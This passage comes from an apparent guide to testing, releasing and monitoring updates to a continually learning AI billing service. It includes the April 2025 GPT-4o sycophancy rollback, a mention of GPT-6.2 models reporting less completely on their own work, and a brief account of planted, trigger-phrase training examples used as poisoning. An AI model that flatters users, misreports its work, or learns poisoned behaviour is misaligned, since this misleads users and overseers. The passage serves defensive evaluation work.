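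To break this loop, the company needs labels from sources the service can't influence, such as meter readings, original tariff documents and staff who work directly from them. It should mark text the service wrote and keep it out of the sources used for checking. It could also have staff handle every request from a small random group of customers, to see what people ask when the service hasn't shaped their earlier experience.

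The number of outside labels needed for training depends on the fault. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect verifier at one step in ten overcame most of the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it at one step in two. Even then, the model usually kept the habit that triggered the faulty verifier and learned to combine it with correct answers. Choosing the labels carefully can reduce the number required. Gupta and Joshi report that in training on majority votes, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted specific problems, but not when they chose them at random. The billing company should therefore keep its random audits for measuring errors and choose additional cases for training, starting with the new tariff.

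## Deciding whether to release an update

Suppose the billing company has retrained its model on a month of confirmed answers about the hourly tariff. The new version may answer those questions better and others worse. The company therefore takes each update through the same steps:

1. Admit or reject the new data.
2. Build a candidate from the admitted data, and recalibrate the detector, the verifier and the confidence scores for it.
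3. Test the candidate offline, on the anchor test set and on recent requests.
4. Run it beside the live system without effect. This is a shadow run: the candidate receives the same requests, but customers see only the live system's answers.
5. Expose a small share of traffic, such as 1% of customers. Engineers call this a canary release.
6. Expand in stages, say to 10%, then half, then everyone, and wait for results at each stage.
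7. Keep the previous version ready to take over, and rehearse the switch back before any customer meets the candidate.

New prompts and memory entries involve no training, but most of the other steps still apply.

| Step | New weights | New prompt | New memory entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data admission | Every batch | Any examples in the prompt | Every entry |
| Offline test | Full | Full | Anchor test set, once for each day's entries |
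| Shadow run and small share of traffic | Yes | Yes | Only for entries that many requests will retrieve |
| Way back | Previous weights | Previous text | Last night's copy of the store, or deletion of one entry |

A new prompt should be tested as thoroughly as new weights because it affects every request at once. Memory entries are easier to undo. If a day's 64 new entries fail the test together and only one is at fault, the team can find it in six more test runs by halving the suspect group each time.

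Smaller changes can also alter a system's risks. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives new safety thresholds, replaced filters and different arrangements for human oversight as examples. If the billing company raises the detector's threshold to reduce its staff's workload, different answers will reach customers even though the model is the same.

### Admitting new data

Each training example needs the same record of where it came from as a memory entry, plus a list of the model versions that trained on it. Unlike a memory entry, an example can't be reliably removed once a model has trained on it. If an example has to be removed, the company can use the list to find every affected version and retrain from an earlier, unaffected one.

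Staff can check a random sample of the labels. If they check 300 of 4,000 labels and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of them are wrong. Examples from novel requests need their own sample, since a random 300 might include only a few. Three labels that all apply the old evening rate would be more worrying than three unrelated errors, because they suggest a consistent fault.

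Privacy is a reason to reject data even when the labels are right. Models sometimes reproduce text they trained on, so one customer's address could turn up in an answer to another customer. The company should remove names, addresses and account numbers before it stores an example, and leave out conversations it has no right to use for training. It can also plant a few invented account numbers in the training data and check whether the candidate completes them.

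Some data may be false on purpose. A group of customers could hold dozens of conversations written to teach the service that it waives late fees. Random checks are weak protection against this, because a sample of 300 would miss all of five planted examples among 4,000 about two times in three. The rule that only staff or the billing records can confirm an answer blocks some of these attempts, and the company can add further defences:

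- Cap the number of examples from one customer or one group of linked accounts.
- Hold back sudden bursts of similar conversations until someone has read them.
- If a batch looks suspicious, train one candidate with it and one without, and compare their answers.

Much of the defence against planted training examples has to come before training, because these examples can teach a model to misbehave only when a particular phrase appears, and an ordinary test set is unlikely to contain that phrase.

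### Testing for lost abilities

A regression test checks whether a new version has lost something the old one could do. Suppose the company wants to notice a fall in accuracy from 92% to 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall. The number of cases it needs is approximately

n = 7.85 · variance / difference²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the two chances it has chosen.

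If each version answers its own random sample, the variances add:

0.92 · 0.08 + 0.90 · 0.10 = 0.1636

With a difference of 0.02, n is about 3,200 cases for each version.

If both versions answer the same cases, the ones that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose 4% of cases turn wrong and 2% turn right. Each case then counts as −1, +1 or 0, and the variance is

0.04 + 0.02 − 0.02² = 0.0596

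n is now only about 1,200. A difficult case is difficult for both versions, so testing them on the same cases removes the luck of which version gets the harder ones.

On 1,200 shared cases, this candidate would break about 48 correct answers and fix about 24 wrong ones. Accuracy would fall by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of √(48 + 24)/1,200, or 0.7 points, so the 95% interval for the loss is 0.6 to 3.4 points.

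A small test can easily miss the same loss. If 12 of 300 answers change from right to wrong and 6 change from wrong to right, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 0.8. A company that releases every update without a statistically significant loss would release this one, and the smaller its test, the more bad updates it would release. It should instead release an update only if it can tolerate the largest loss in the interval. Ruling out small losses takes many test cases, though fewer when the update changes few answers. Reducing the margin of error to half a point takes about 9,200 cases when 6% of answers change between right and wrong, and about 3,100 when 2% do.

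The billing company's requirement is stricter than any limit on net loss. Of every 1,000 requests that the first version got right, this candidate would still get only about 957 right, instead of the required 999. It would fail even if it had corrected as many answers as it spoiled, and those corrections wouldn't help the customers who used to get right answers.

A language model may also answer the same question differently on two runs, so the team should first run the current version twice and compare the answers. If 1% of the right answers turn wrong by chance, no update could meet the requirement. The team would then have to run each case several times and count it as lost only if most of the runs fail.

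The total can also hide a loss in one kind of request. A random sample of 1,200 cases contains only about 24 novel ones, so the test needs a larger quota of those. But testing many kinds separately makes false alarms more likely. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. When one kind fails, the team can retest it on fresh cases before rejecting the candidate.

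### Why every version faces the same anchor test set

Suppose the company releases a version every week and allows each one to score up to half a point lower than the previous week's. After 52 releases, the service's score could have fallen 26 points, from 92% to 66%, even though every release passed.

Comparing candidates with the first version prevents this. The accumulated loss reaches 2 points after four releases, and with changes of the size in the example above, a test on 1,200 anchor cases would have about an 80% chance of detecting it. The developers shouldn't use the anchor test set to choose among candidates. If they pick the candidate that scores best on it every week for a year, they will end up with a version that suits those particular cases.

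The anchor test checks only whether the candidate has kept its old abilities. It contains no questions about the new tariff, so the company also compares the candidate with the live version on recent requests.

### From shadow run to full release

A shadow run compares both versions on a large number of current requests. If they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so staff only have to label the requests where the answers differ. Ordinary software can find these, because the model already puts amounts, dates and rules into separate fields.

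Suppose the current version and the update give different answers to 900 of a day's 10,000 requests. Staff read both answers to each and find that the update is wrong on 400 that the current version got right, and right on 200 that it got wrong. Both versions are wrong on the other 300. The update therefore lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.24 points. If staff had read 900 randomly chosen requests instead, the standard error would have been about 0.8 points.

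The candidate mustn't act during a shadow run, or a customer could receive two refunds, so its payment commands have to go to a simulation. The run also can't show how customers would respond to the candidate's answers, because they are reacting to the live system's answers.

The company needs a canary release, in which the candidate handles a small share of traffic before a full release. It should assign customers to versions at random and keep each customer on one version, so that nobody gets two conflicting explanations of the same bill. One percent of traffic is 100 requests a day. If the candidate had a serious fault and got only 70% of its draft answers right, staff reading all 100 would find about 30 errors on the first day instead of 8. A full release would have produced about 2,200 extra errors that day instead of 22.

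A canary release is much worse at finding small losses. Even if the company knew the live version's accuracy exactly, it would need about 1,800 requests to notice a fall from 92% to 90%. That takes 18 days if the canary receives 1% of traffic and two days if it receives 10%. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 has about an even chance of not appearing in a week at 1%. A company that releases weekly therefore has to rely mostly on the offline test and the shadow run to find small losses.

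The company should write down in advance what result will stop the expansion. Otherwise the people who built the update will have to decide under pressure whether a day of poor results was just chance.

A rollback has to restore everything that changed. The company must restore the previous prompt, detector settings and verifier along with the previous weights, because it calibrated them together. Notes that the new version wrote after its release may also be wrong, so the company needs a copy of the memory store from before the release, and staff must decide which later entries to keep. Rolling back doesn't reverse refunds that the new version issued. The old version will also lack information about a tariff that started last week, so staff must have time to handle the extra requests.

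### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that got through the company's checks and had to be withdrawn within days. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

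| Check before release | What it covered or found |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Results were generally good, including on behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | These mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers said that the model "felt" slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | The release process had none |

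OpenAI released the update because its measurements were good, although a few people were uneasy about it. The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model is given before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

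OpenAI says that its user trial lacked the right signals. More specifically, the trial may have missed the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had been trained on the same kind of feedback. A model that has learned to please users should do well in a test of whether it pleases them, so a larger or longer trial with the same measures would probably have given the same reassuring result. The billing company would make this mistake if it judged updates by customer ratings, since people like to hear that they are owed a refund.

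Tests of the individual changes didn't show how they would combine, and tests of the combination didn't measure the behaviour that went wrong. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations and an early trial for volunteers. It also said it would block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative. The last promise matters most here, because the testers' doubts were the only warning the company had. This account comes from OpenAI and omits the scores, so outsiders can't tell how clear the warning was.

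### Safety behaviour in a model that keeps changing

A model learns to refuse harmful requests and to be honest about what it failed to do, so further training can weaken both behaviours. Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning even on harmless examples can make a model comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. The GPT-4o update shows that even an experienced developer can accidentally weaken a behaviour it cares about. In a 2026 case, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models reported less completely on their own work than an earlier version did, although the finding doesn't establish which part of the training was responsible.

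The billing company therefore needs a separate safety set in its regression test. This would include attempts to talk the service into a refund, requests for another customer's details, and questions the service should pass to staff. The company should run the set after every update, even when the new data seems harmless, and give it its own limit so that better answers about tariffs can't make up for answering a request the service used to refuse.

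*What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk first given in 2025 and repeated with updated slides in February 2026, uses reinforcement learning from feedback as its example of a method that assumes a fixed model. This training shapes a model's behaviour before release, but nothing guarantees that the behaviour will last if the model goes on learning afterwards. The talk also draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web, in which revising one belief can disturb others. If models work this way, testing only the subject of an update isn't enough.

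The objection is weaker for a company that releases a version each week, because each version stays fixed while the tests run. It is much stronger for a system that changes during a conversation, because the version that passed the tests no longer exists when the next customer arrives. A service that learns every night could run the automatic tests nightly and the full review weekly, and stop learning whenever a review is overdue.

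An early attempt to build such checks into the system came from the US Navy. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, proposed a framework for software that would track activity on the decks of aircraft carriers. Each image classifier has a reserved set of weights and an active set that keeps learning. The active weights replace the reserved ones only under three conditions:

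1. A human supervisor approves, unless the operators have switched this requirement off.
2. The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
3. The current weights fail those standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and the operators have chosen to maximise performance.

The second condition partly serves as an anchor test set because it limits how far small losses can add up. If the standard is 90% and the system starts at 92%, a replacement fails once the total loss exceeds two points. The third condition avoids the risk of an update when the current version is good enough. A separate monitor keeps a test set to detect forgetting, and it can alert people, start retraining or shut the system down. The live images are unlabeled, so the monitor can't measure accuracy on them and uses confidence-like scores instead.

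Goodman and colleagues tried the framework only on small images of rotated digits. A classifier trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees correctly identified 100% of digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining during use kept accuracy higher in a trial they call slowly changing (5 to 20 degrees per step), but made no significant difference in one they call quickly changing (10 degrees per step). Because these speeds overlap, speed may not be the whole explanation. Each trial had only three runs. They did not test the components meant to predict failures and certify the system's future behaviour.

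### How the law treats systems that change

Changing models pose the same problem for product regulation as for assurance cases. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Changes generally require another submission.

The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, an idea it proposed in 2019. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan contain

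- the changes the manufacturer intends to make,
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each. StarFish Medical, an engineering firm, says the guidance covers both models that update automatically and models that people update. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a change outside the plan can still require a new submission.

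Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices don't use these plans, according to research reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), so experience with them is limited. But a billing company could use a similar plan without any regulator. The plan might allow weekly retraining on confirmed questions about existing tariffs, with the tests and limits above, and require a full review before the service handles a new kind of request.

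The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A billing service would probably fall outside that category. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's definition of a "substantial modification". It is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, and Schnurr notes that a customer who makes such a modification becomes the legal provider of the modified system.

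According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it at the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that the change must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future updates broadly, but they must also assess whatever they describe.

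According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The billing company guards against this risk by keeping the service's own text out of the sources used for checking.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets new dates for the requirements on high-risk systems, including Article 15. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk under EU product legislation. The assessments under Article 43 check compliance with these requirements, so there is little to assess before then. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if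 their design changes significantly afterwards, so releasing an update is a legal decision as well as a technical one. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

It is still unclear which changes count as routine updates. Schnurr gives the example of a recruitment tool whose vendor replaces the underlying language model, or whose user lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. Lowering the cut-off alters who gets an interview without changing the code or training data. As of June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines, and Schnurr suggested that the guidelines list changes that do and don't count as routine.

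The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not "testing in real world conditions". It provides a regulated route for such tests of high-risk systems, but Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. For these models, it therefore matters a great deal whether a trial on live traffic with a few users counts as real-world testing.

The rules also apply to one system at a time. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses a model that rates patients' risk before surgery, and other vendors' systems use the rating to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. The risk model's vendor retrains it under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may get worse even though nobody has changed it. The update would probably not count as a substantial modification. Finding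 the problem before it put a patient at risk would require testing the systems together, with the new ratings feeding the old alarms.

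## Measuring reliability in production

After releasing an update, the billing company still has to check whether at most 1 in 1,000 delivered answers is wrong, while the requests and the service keep changing. Official guidance offers little help. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops held in 2025. They found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary, but no trusted standards for doing it. Their report sorts monitoring into six categories, from whether a system still works as intended to its effects on society, and lists unsolved problems rather than prescribing methods.

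### What to measure

| Measure | How the company calculates it | True labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers delivered | Errors in a random sample of delivered answers | Yes, and staff have to produce them specially |
| Right answers withheld | Withheld drafts that agree with the answer staff gave | Yes, but staff answer these requests anyway |
| Novel inputs missed | New kinds of request in a random sample of unflagged ones | Only whether the request is new |
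| Harm-weighted error | Each error multiplied by its cost | Yes, and a cost for each kind of error |
| Time to detect and to recover | Days from the first bad answer to the alarm, then to the last bad answer | Afterwards, to date the first bad answer |
| Improvement with use | Accuracy compared with a group on an older version | Yes, for both versions |

Harm-weighted error can change even when the number of errors stays the same. At the earlier costs of £3 for a wrong explanation and £200 for a mistaken refund, 56 wrong explanations cost £168, but 55 wrong explanations and one mistaken refund cost £365. Harm also depends on how long a fault lasts. A fault that adds 100 wrong answers a day produces 700 if the company takes six days to notice it and one to fix it, but 200 if the company notices it after one day.

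Labels are expensive, so companies also watch signals that don't need them. Input statistics can show within hours that more customers are asking about the hourly tariff, but they can't show whether the answers are right. They also don't reveal a price change if customers keep asking the same questions. The model's average confidence matches its accuracy only while the model stays calibrated.

Complaints point to real errors, but a customer who receives too large a refund is unlikely to complain. One participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore automatic surveys unless they were unhappy. When staff change the service's draft, the override can reveal an error, but only in drafts that staff see. If overrides become rarer, the drafts may have improved or the staff may be too busy to read them carefully.

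These signals are most useful for deciding where to look. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend monitoring intermediate results as well as inputs and outputs, because an error in one component can spread to the next. In the billing service, a sudden change in the tariff codes that the request classifier passes on would be a reason to label more of those answers that day.

A judge can also stretch a small number of human labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two like this:

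estimated error rate = rate according to the judge on unlabelled answers + average of (true error − judged error) on labelled answers

The second term corrects the judge's bias, so the method needs no assumption about how good the judge is. Monitoring without any labels does need such assumptions, which Zhang and colleagues point out are hard to validate.

Suppose the company wants to track the error rate of the service's drafts before any checks, which is 8%. With 300 staff labels a day and a judge that disagrees with staff on 3% of drafts, combining the two gives an estimate about as precise as one from 680 staff labels alone. But delivered answers have an error rate of only around 0.1%, so a judge that disagrees with staff on even 1% of them would add more noise than information. Zhang and colleagues let the monitor rely less on the judge, and in this case the monitor would almost ignore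 it.

### Proving the 1-in-1,000 limit

Suppose staff check n randomly chosen delivered answers and find no errors. A service exactly at the limit would pass this test with probability 0.999^n. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit, that probability must be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2

The company therefore needs 2,995 answers without an error. But a service that is twice as good as required, with 1 wrong answer in 2,000, passes only 0.9995^2,995 = 22% of the time. A larger test that allows some errors is fairer to it:

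| Errors allowed | Answers needed, rounded | Passes at half the limit | Passes at a tenth of the limit | Days at 300 labels a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% | 10 |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% | 92% | 16 |
| 5 | 10,520 | 57% | 99.9% | 35 |
| 12 | 19,450 | 82% | Nearly 100% | 65 |

All four tests give a service at the limit a 5% chance of passing. The company has to choose one in advance. If it starts with the first test and moves to the next whenever an error turns up, a bad service gets several chances to pass.

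The labels have to be very accurate too. If staff wrongly mark 1 right answer in 1,000 as an error, a perfect service will appear to make about three errors in 2,995 answers and fail. As in the verifier tests, a second person should recheck every apparent error. Overlooked errors are more dangerous because nobody rechecks them. If staff notice only half the wrong answers, a service that passes may still get up to 1 answer in 500 wrong.

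### When updates arrive faster than evidence

At 300 labels a day, even the smallest test takes ten days. If the company updates the service every week, each version gets only 2,100 labels. Finding no errors among them would show that the error rate is below about 1 in 700. With nightly updates, the 300 labels for each version could show only that the rate is below 1 in 100. On either schedule, the company would never have the evidence it requires for the version its customers are using.

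*AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that 17 had low confidence that model updates improved their products. At 19 of the companies, developers did the testing as a side task. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in production or pilot use. They found that 74% of the deployed agents relied mainly on human evaluation. One team kept old models running beside new ones because newer models could break its agent. Both samples are small, and Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks.

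The simplest way to get more evidence is to update less often. A release every three months leaves time for the 65-day test and 25 days to benefit from the result. But between releases, the service keeps making mistakes that staff have already corrected. Saving the corrections as notes doesn't avoid the problem, because each new note is also an update.

The company could instead sample more heavily where errors are likely. Suppose a service at half the limit delivers 8,000 answers a day, and the verifier's scores identify a group of 800 that includes 80% of the errors. Staff use 120 of their 300 labels on this group and 180 on the other 7,200 answers. Using the same weighting as the earlier audits, each error found in the first group counts as 800/120, or about 6.7, wrong answers, and each error found in the second counts as 7,200/180, or 40.

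This halves the variance of the estimated error rate, as doubling the number of labels would. But it makes an error-free sample weaker proof, because the scores may be misleading and the larger group, which has 90% of the answers, now gets only 60% of the labels. To rule out the worst case, the company would need about 4,500 labels without an error instead of 2,995.

Paired comparison, which the company already uses to test candidates, makes better use of the labels. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use it to test whether making a language model cheaper to run has damaged it. If the two versions are equally accurate, each case that only one gets right is equally likely to favour either version, so the chance that 15 or more of 20 such cases go against the new one is about 2%. The researchers found that the test could confirm accuracy losses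 as small as 0.3%. They also warn that the same model can answer differently on different hardware, even with random sampling switched off.

For the billing company, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Put one version, A, through a long test. Suppose it makes 6 errors in 17,000 delivered answers, so its rate is below 0.70 per 1,000 with 95% confidence.
2. Release version B and keep A in a shadow run.
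3. Have staff label the answers that differ. If there are at most 300 a day, they can read them all.
4. Suppose that after a week and 56,000 answers, B has been wrong 14 times where A was right, and right 6 times where A was wrong. B's rate is then higher by 0.14 per 1,000, and by less than 0.27 with 95% confidence.
5. Add the two bounds. B's rate is below 0.97 per 1,000, just inside the limit. Because either bound could be wrong, the combined confidence is at least 90% rather than 95%.

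This comparison gives weekly evidence as long as updates change few answers and A's error rate hasn't changed since the long test. A new tariff could raise that error rate without the comparison showing it, because both versions might make the same mistake. Staff therefore still need to label a random sample of answers.

A fourth option is to pool the labels from several versions. Five weekly versions give 10,500 labels, nearly enough for the test that allows five errors. But passing it would show only that the versions' average error rate was below the limit, which the latest version could still exceed. If four versions had a rate of 0.25 per 1,000 and the latest had 3 per 1,000, the average would be 0.8.

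The company can't judge the latest version's reliability without assuming something about how it relates to earlier versions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studies the value of such an assumption, using the example of a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and must now be shown to be safe in summer. The assessor states how confident she is that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, and the method calculates the lowest confidence in the car's safety that is consistent with her stated beliefs.

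In their numerical example, she is 90% sure. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the confidence that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, only as much as about 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter scenarios would add less and less. The method covers a change in driving conditions but not software updates, which the researchers leave to future work.

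An earlier paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), did consider a new software version. It calculates how far a car must drive without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that it is 100 times safer than a human driver. In one example, the original version, A, needs 69 million miles. After A has driven them, the new version, B, still needs 170 million, even though the assessor is 80% confident that B is safer than A. B needs more miles because the assessor's belief that it is probably safer than A is a weaker starting point than her independent grounds for confidence in A's design. A's miles would count in full towards B only if she were certain that B was safer.

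*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter still, requiring reliability evidence to come from the same version of the software. It expresses doubt that data from older versions can support claims about learned components, because nobody can explain what has changed inside them. Pooling is therefore a weak substitute for the paired comparison for the billing service.

Vehicle makers can also limit harm while evidence builds up. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which bases each stage of deployment on how safe the next period is likely to be, given safe operation so far. An unproven version of the software can operate, but only where its failures would do limited damage.

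### Noticing a change

A drift test compares recent data with a reference period. The company might compare the share of requests about each tariff, or the distribution of confidence scores. If questions about the hourly tariff rise from 200 to 300 a day, the test will detect it at once, since chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 45. With 10,000 requests a day, though, the test will also detect many changes that don't matter, such as more customers writing in the evening. A drift alarm is a reason to label some of the affected answers, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

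False alarms add up over repeated tests, as they do over many kinds of request. If a daily test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated a standard test on a judge's scores after every new observation, which gave a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that several widely used drift detectors have a similar weakness. One of them, ADWIN, limits false alarms within each window of data but not over the whole life of the system.

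A higher alarm threshold causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a problem. Suppose the company raises an alarm when staff find at least six errors in a week's 2,100 labels. A service with an error rate at the limit would trigger the alarm in about 2% of weeks. If the error rate doubled, the alarm would go off in about 25% of weeks, so the company would take about four weeks on average to notice.

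Some newer methods remain valid however often anyone looks at the data. They work like a series of bets:

1. Start with £1 and bet that the error rate is above 1 in 1,000.
2. Multiply the stake by 5 for each wrong answer in the sample and by 0.996 for each right one. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this bet is fair, and below that it loses money on average.
3. Raise an alarm if the stake ever reaches £20.

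If the bets are fair or worse, the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most 1 in 20. The monitor's false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5% over its whole life, even if staff look at it after every answer. Three errors among 300 answers on the first day would multiply the stake by 38, which is enough to raise an alarm.

However, a day without errors cuts the stake to 30% of its value. After ten such days the stake is below a thousandth of a penny, and a fault that began then would take much longer to detect. One solution is to start a new £1 bet every day and raise the alarm when all the bets together reach £365. False alarms then come at least a year apart on average, and two days in a row with three errors each would be enough to trigger the alarm. The running average in Zhang and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. After 100 days at an 8% error rate, ten days at 16% raise the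 average only to 8.7%, so the company should restart the calculation with each release.

These guarantees hold only if the data meet the method's assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tried such detectors on real streams of forecasts, and they raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The automatic response to the alarms also caused damage. The paper recommends counting how often a detector fires on known clean data, and testing the response separately from the detector. In the billing service, errors may come in bursts because one misread rule affects many customers, so the service could break the limit on some days even if it met it over the year. An alarm should therefore first lead staff to collect more labels, rather than trigger an automatic rollback.

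One monitor for the whole service can also miss a fault in one part of it. Li simulated a mild drop in quality confined to a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even when an expensive judge checked 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each topic detected it at the same cost. But each separate monitor needs a higher threshold. With 20 tariffs, the threshold would rise from £20 to £400.

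### Separating learning from other changes

If a judge does the scoring, a fall in the score may mean that the judge has changed. To check for this, Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that humans have labelled. The service can't affect these answers, so a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. When Li replaced one version of a judge with another, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. After a switch to a stricter scoring prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. If the monitors for the service's scores and for this gap raise alarms at about the same time, the method always attributes the change to the judge, so it could overlook a real fault in the service that began in the same week as a change in the judge.

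Late labels can make recent answers look better than they are. Suppose 40% of the billing service's wrong answers are found within a week, through complaints or corrected bills, and 90% within two months. If the true error rate is steady, last week's answers will appear to have less than half the error rate of those from two months ago. The company should give each week's answers the same amount of time for errors to be found, for example by counting only errors found within seven days of each answer. A random audit avoids the delay for the answers it covers.

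Changes in traffic can hide the effect of learning or be mistaken for it. Suppose the service gets 92% of its draft answers right in January and 94% in June, but many customers have moved to the hourly tariff in between, and questions about that tariff are harder. If a randomly chosen control group still uses January's version, and that version gets only 89% right in June, the updates have added five points. If January's version had got 95% right in June, the updates would have made the service worse, even though its accuracy had risen since January.

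A control group of one percent of customers would send about 100 requests a day. If staff labelled every answer, they would know the group's accuracy to within two percentage points after about ten days. The system serving this group should keep the old weights, prompts and notes, but it needs the current price list, or the comparison will mostly measure the effect of old prices. It should also get urgent safety fixes. Customers in the group may receive worse answers for months, so the company could instead keep the old version in a shadow run on everyone's requests. A shadow run harms nobody and allows a paired comparison, but it leaves out customers' reactions.

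Each comparison measures the combined effect of all the updates. The gain described earlier, found by comparing the service with its memory on and off, measures only the effect of what it has stored.

### Faults that evaluations missed

In August and September 2025, three faults made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers, although nobody had changed their weights. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer contexts. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a fault in the compiler (the software that translates programs into machine instructions), could discard the most probable next token.

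A similar episode followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the software around the models. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. The third added an instruction to write shorter answers.

| Fault or change | Began | Anthropic's fix |
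|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September, reaching every platform by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April |

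The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

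A fault like this barely changes average accuracy. If it had lowered accuracy from 92% to 82% on 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.08 percentage points. A random sample of 300 answers would have contained two or three affected answers. Recording which server handled each request and comparing accuracy by server would have made the difference much easier to see.

Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases. It says the evaluations didn't capture what users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like ordinary variation until late in the month, when the company opened an investigation.

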